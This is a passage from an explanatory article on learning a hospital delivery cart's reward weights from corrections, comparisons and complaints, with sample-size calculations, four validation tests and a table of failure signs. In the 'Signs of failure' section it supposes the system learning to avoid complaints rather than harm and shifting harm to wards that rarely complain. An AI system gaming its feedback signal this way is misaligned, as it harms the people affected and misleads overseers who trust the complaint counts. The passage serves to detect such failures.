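The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each result, and the software adds up the losses from all three kinds. The random variations are a weak point for the cart, because one might be a better route that the nurse didn't know about.

In their first simulation, each simulated person gave a robot arm six pieces of feedback on how to carry a cup. A mix of two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than using only one or two kinds of feedback. Corrections alone did better than comparisons alone, probably because the robot updated its plan after each correction, so the next one addressed what was still wrong.

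However, six corrections also did better than three corrections and three comparisons, so adding comparisons did not automatically help. If a hospital can collect only a little feedback, another correction may be more useful than asking for a comparison while the cart is still making obvious mistakes.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, again with six pieces of feedback per method. The joint model had the lowest regret, though not every difference was significant. The rival methods used different learning algorithms as well as different feedback, and none used only corrections or only comparisons, so we can't tell from this study how much combining feedback types contributed.

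Mehta and Losey's reward function is a neural network with no readable weights. In another simulation, they compared it with a method that adjusts the weights of known features after each correction. The feature-based method did as well or better when the robot had all the relevant features, but generally worse when one was missing. The hospital should therefore keep its weighted sum as long as its list of features seems complete.

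### Corrections first, then chosen comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that collecting demonstrations before choosing comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. This is because the software can use demonstrations to choose better comparisons, but can't choose which demonstrations it receives. The same argument should apply to complaints and corrections, which the hospital can't choose either.

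Merker and colleagues show how to use the first stage without keeping its mistakes. Their software sorts features into those that people taught consistently, those they taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps its estimates for the first group, discards those for the second and sets the weights of the third close to zero. It then chooses the comparison that should provide the most information, which will usually involve a poorly taught feature.

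In simulation, this performed 13.0% better than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% better after ten. The twelve people in the study also taught a simulated arm more successfully with it. Telling them which feature the robot was unsure about helped further and made the questions easier.

But such an explanation can hide the tradeoff. If the cart tells a patient to think only about near passes, the patient will choose the route with fewer, however long it takes. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance rose over the first few explained comparisons and then fell, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature. The hospital should mention both sides of the tradeoff, for example "this route takes four minutes longer and has one fewer near pass".

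### How many comparisons the cart needs

Suppose corrections have narrowed w to between 3 and 5. The hospital then asks people whether they would accept a longer delivery to avoid one near pass, each time offering a delay in the middle of the remaining range. Each correct answer halves the range, so four correct answers reduce its width from 2 to 0.125.

Getting at least as close from a starting range of 0 to 10 would take seven answers, so the corrections save only three questions. They are more useful for showing that the tradeoff between delay and near passes needs attention.

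Real answers contain errors. The first question offers four minutes, which is the true weight, so either answer is acceptable. The next three offers are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 minutes away from the true weight. At β = 1, people answer these correctly 62%, 56% and 53% of the time. They answer all three correctly only 19% of the time, and otherwise the final range would exclude the true weight.

The hospital should instead ask many people about delays near the likely weight and fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the answers. Even if every offer is close to the true weight, where answers are most informative, the standard error after n answers is about 2 ÷ (β√n). This gives the following numbers at β = 1:

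| Required precision (95% interval) | Answers needed | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | About 15 | Ranking routes A, B and C |
| ±0.3 | About 170 | Choosing between D and E |
| ±0.0625 | About 3,900 | Matching four error-free answers |

If people were three times as reliable, the hospital would need a ninth as many answers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors typically took up to five seconds to compare video clips. At five seconds each, 170 answers would take 14 minutes. Judging hospital routes would probably take longer, but the survey would still be small. The highest precision, measuring the weight to within four seconds of delay, would take over five hours of answers and is hardly worth it.

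Unlike complaints, this approach also doesn't require the hospital to first measure how reliable people are or how much they tolerate. The hospital can vary its offers to find the delay at which people split evenly, and that delay is the near-pass weight whatever the value of β.

Shao and colleagues prove that when a system asks people to compare policies, or complete ways of acting, the number of questions doesn't have to grow much faster than the number of features. They assume that people answer correctly unless two policies are too close in value to tell apart.

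A policy can have several possible outcomes, so people need a readable summary of it. Shao and colleagues give the example of a drive to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten but three hours if there is an accident, compared with a subway ride that always takes an hour. They show that a few typical trips and their probabilities are enough to represent a policy's average value.

Such questions would solve the cart's problem with the unreliable lift. If the hospital asked people to choose between route B and the lift, with its two possible journey times, their answers would show whether w is above 4.

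### Four tests of the learned weights

The procedure below follows from the problems described so far. The hospital should set aside the data for each test before fitting the weights.

1. Predict complaints that the software has not seen.
2. Ask randomly chosen people to compare outcomes near the learned tradeoff.
3. Inspect a random sample of deliveries.
4. Try the cart in a new environment.

For the first test, the hospital could hold out every fifth week of complaints and check whether the fitted model predicts which deliveries drew them. The fitted model should do better than one that gives every delivery the same chance of a complaint. Holding out whole weeks is better than holding out single complaints, because several people may complain about the same incident.

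A model can pass this test with badly wrong weights. The value of 0.4 that resulted from patients' low reporting rate would also predict the next month's complaints well, because patients would still report fewer of their grievances. The test can detect that a model has learned accidents of one period, but not that it has learned differences in how often people complain.

The second test has to include people who have never complained. If the learned weight is 4, the hospital offers them a delivery that takes four minutes longer but has one fewer near pass, and about half should accept if the weight is correct. If the true weight is 4 but the software has learned 0.4, the hospital offers a delivery that takes only 24 seconds longer, and 97% would accept at β = 1. With 100 answers, the standard error is about 5 percentage points when half accept, so the test would usually detect an error as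 small as 0.5 in the weight.

An even split can also hide a disagreement between groups. If all the nurses refuse four extra minutes and all the patients accept, the total is still 50%. The hospital should look at each group separately and vary the delay. If everyone had a weight of 4, about 88% would accept a delay of two minutes, whereas two firmly opposed groups would still split evenly. If the groups are opposed in this way, somebody has to decide how much each one counts, because collecting more answers won't settle it.

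For the third test, inspectors review perhaps 100 randomly chosen deliveries without knowing which ones led to complaints. They count near passes, delays and alarms, and look for harms outside the cost function, such as a blocked lift. If they find no problem in 100 deliveries, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so rare and serious harms need a larger sample or a separate safety test.

The fourth test checks whether the weights work when the choices are different. The designers freeze the weights, simulate the cart in another building and look for routes with new tradeoffs, such as D and E or the noisy and quiet routes. People familiar with that building then compare the cart's choice with the next-best route. They should judge the cart's behaviour rather than the learned numbers, because Metz and colleagues found that a reward function's accuracy did not reliably predict performance.

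If the cart fails a test, the hospital can use the results to correct the cart's weights. The hospital then needs new people and deliveries for the next test, because the cart will do well on cases the designers have just used to improve it.

### Signs of failure

Some problems appear between tests. Suppose complaints fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000 deliveries, but inspectors find that 10% of deliveries are bad both before and after. The service is no better, but customers now report only 1 in 10 bad deliveries instead of 1 in 5. People may have given up complaining, or the system may have learned to avoid complaints rather than harm (see "Training language models on users' negative feedback").

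| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints halve while inspected quality stays the same | People report less, or the system avoids complaints without reducing harm | Survey randomly chosen people again |
| A weight stays at its starting value | No feedback has affected it | Start from another value and see whether the result changes with it |
| A weight changes sharply without one person's complaints | That person dominates the data | Refit the weights without each frequent complainer in turn |
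| Near passes increase on wards that rarely complain | The cart has moved the harm to quieter people | Compare sensor records between wards |
| The model predicts complaints well, but the random survey disagrees with its weights | Some groups report more than others | Estimate each group's reporting rate |

The second check would reveal the problem with v, the weight on noise alarms, which stays wherever the designers start it.

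### When to use each kind of feedback

In the last column, "experiment" means a study tested the choice or something close to it, and "reasoning" means the choice follows from arguments or calculations.

| Situation | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors are rare, and nobody can select informative pairs | Complaints, especially stops | Experiment with simulated people, for stops only |
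| Designers can choose the pairs freely | Comparisons | Experiment with simulated people, supported by proofs |
| People can give only a few signals, and the robot updates after each | Corrections, or a mixture with demonstrations and comparisons | Experiment with simulated people |
| A supervisor watches throughout and reports how late each takeover was | Interventions | Experiment with human experts in a driving simulator |
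| Earlier teaching left one feature unclear | Both, with comparisons aimed at that feature | Experiment with 12 people, after demonstrations rather than complaints |
| A close decision depends on the exact weight | Both, with corrections first | Reasoning |
| The people who complain differ from the others affected | Comparisons by a random sample | Reasoning |
| The list of features may be incomplete | Complaints in words | Reasoning |
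| Conditions change after the system is in use | Both, with complaints as a warning and comparisons to measure the change | Reasoning |
| People cannot notice the harm | Neither; use inspections and sensors | Reasoning |
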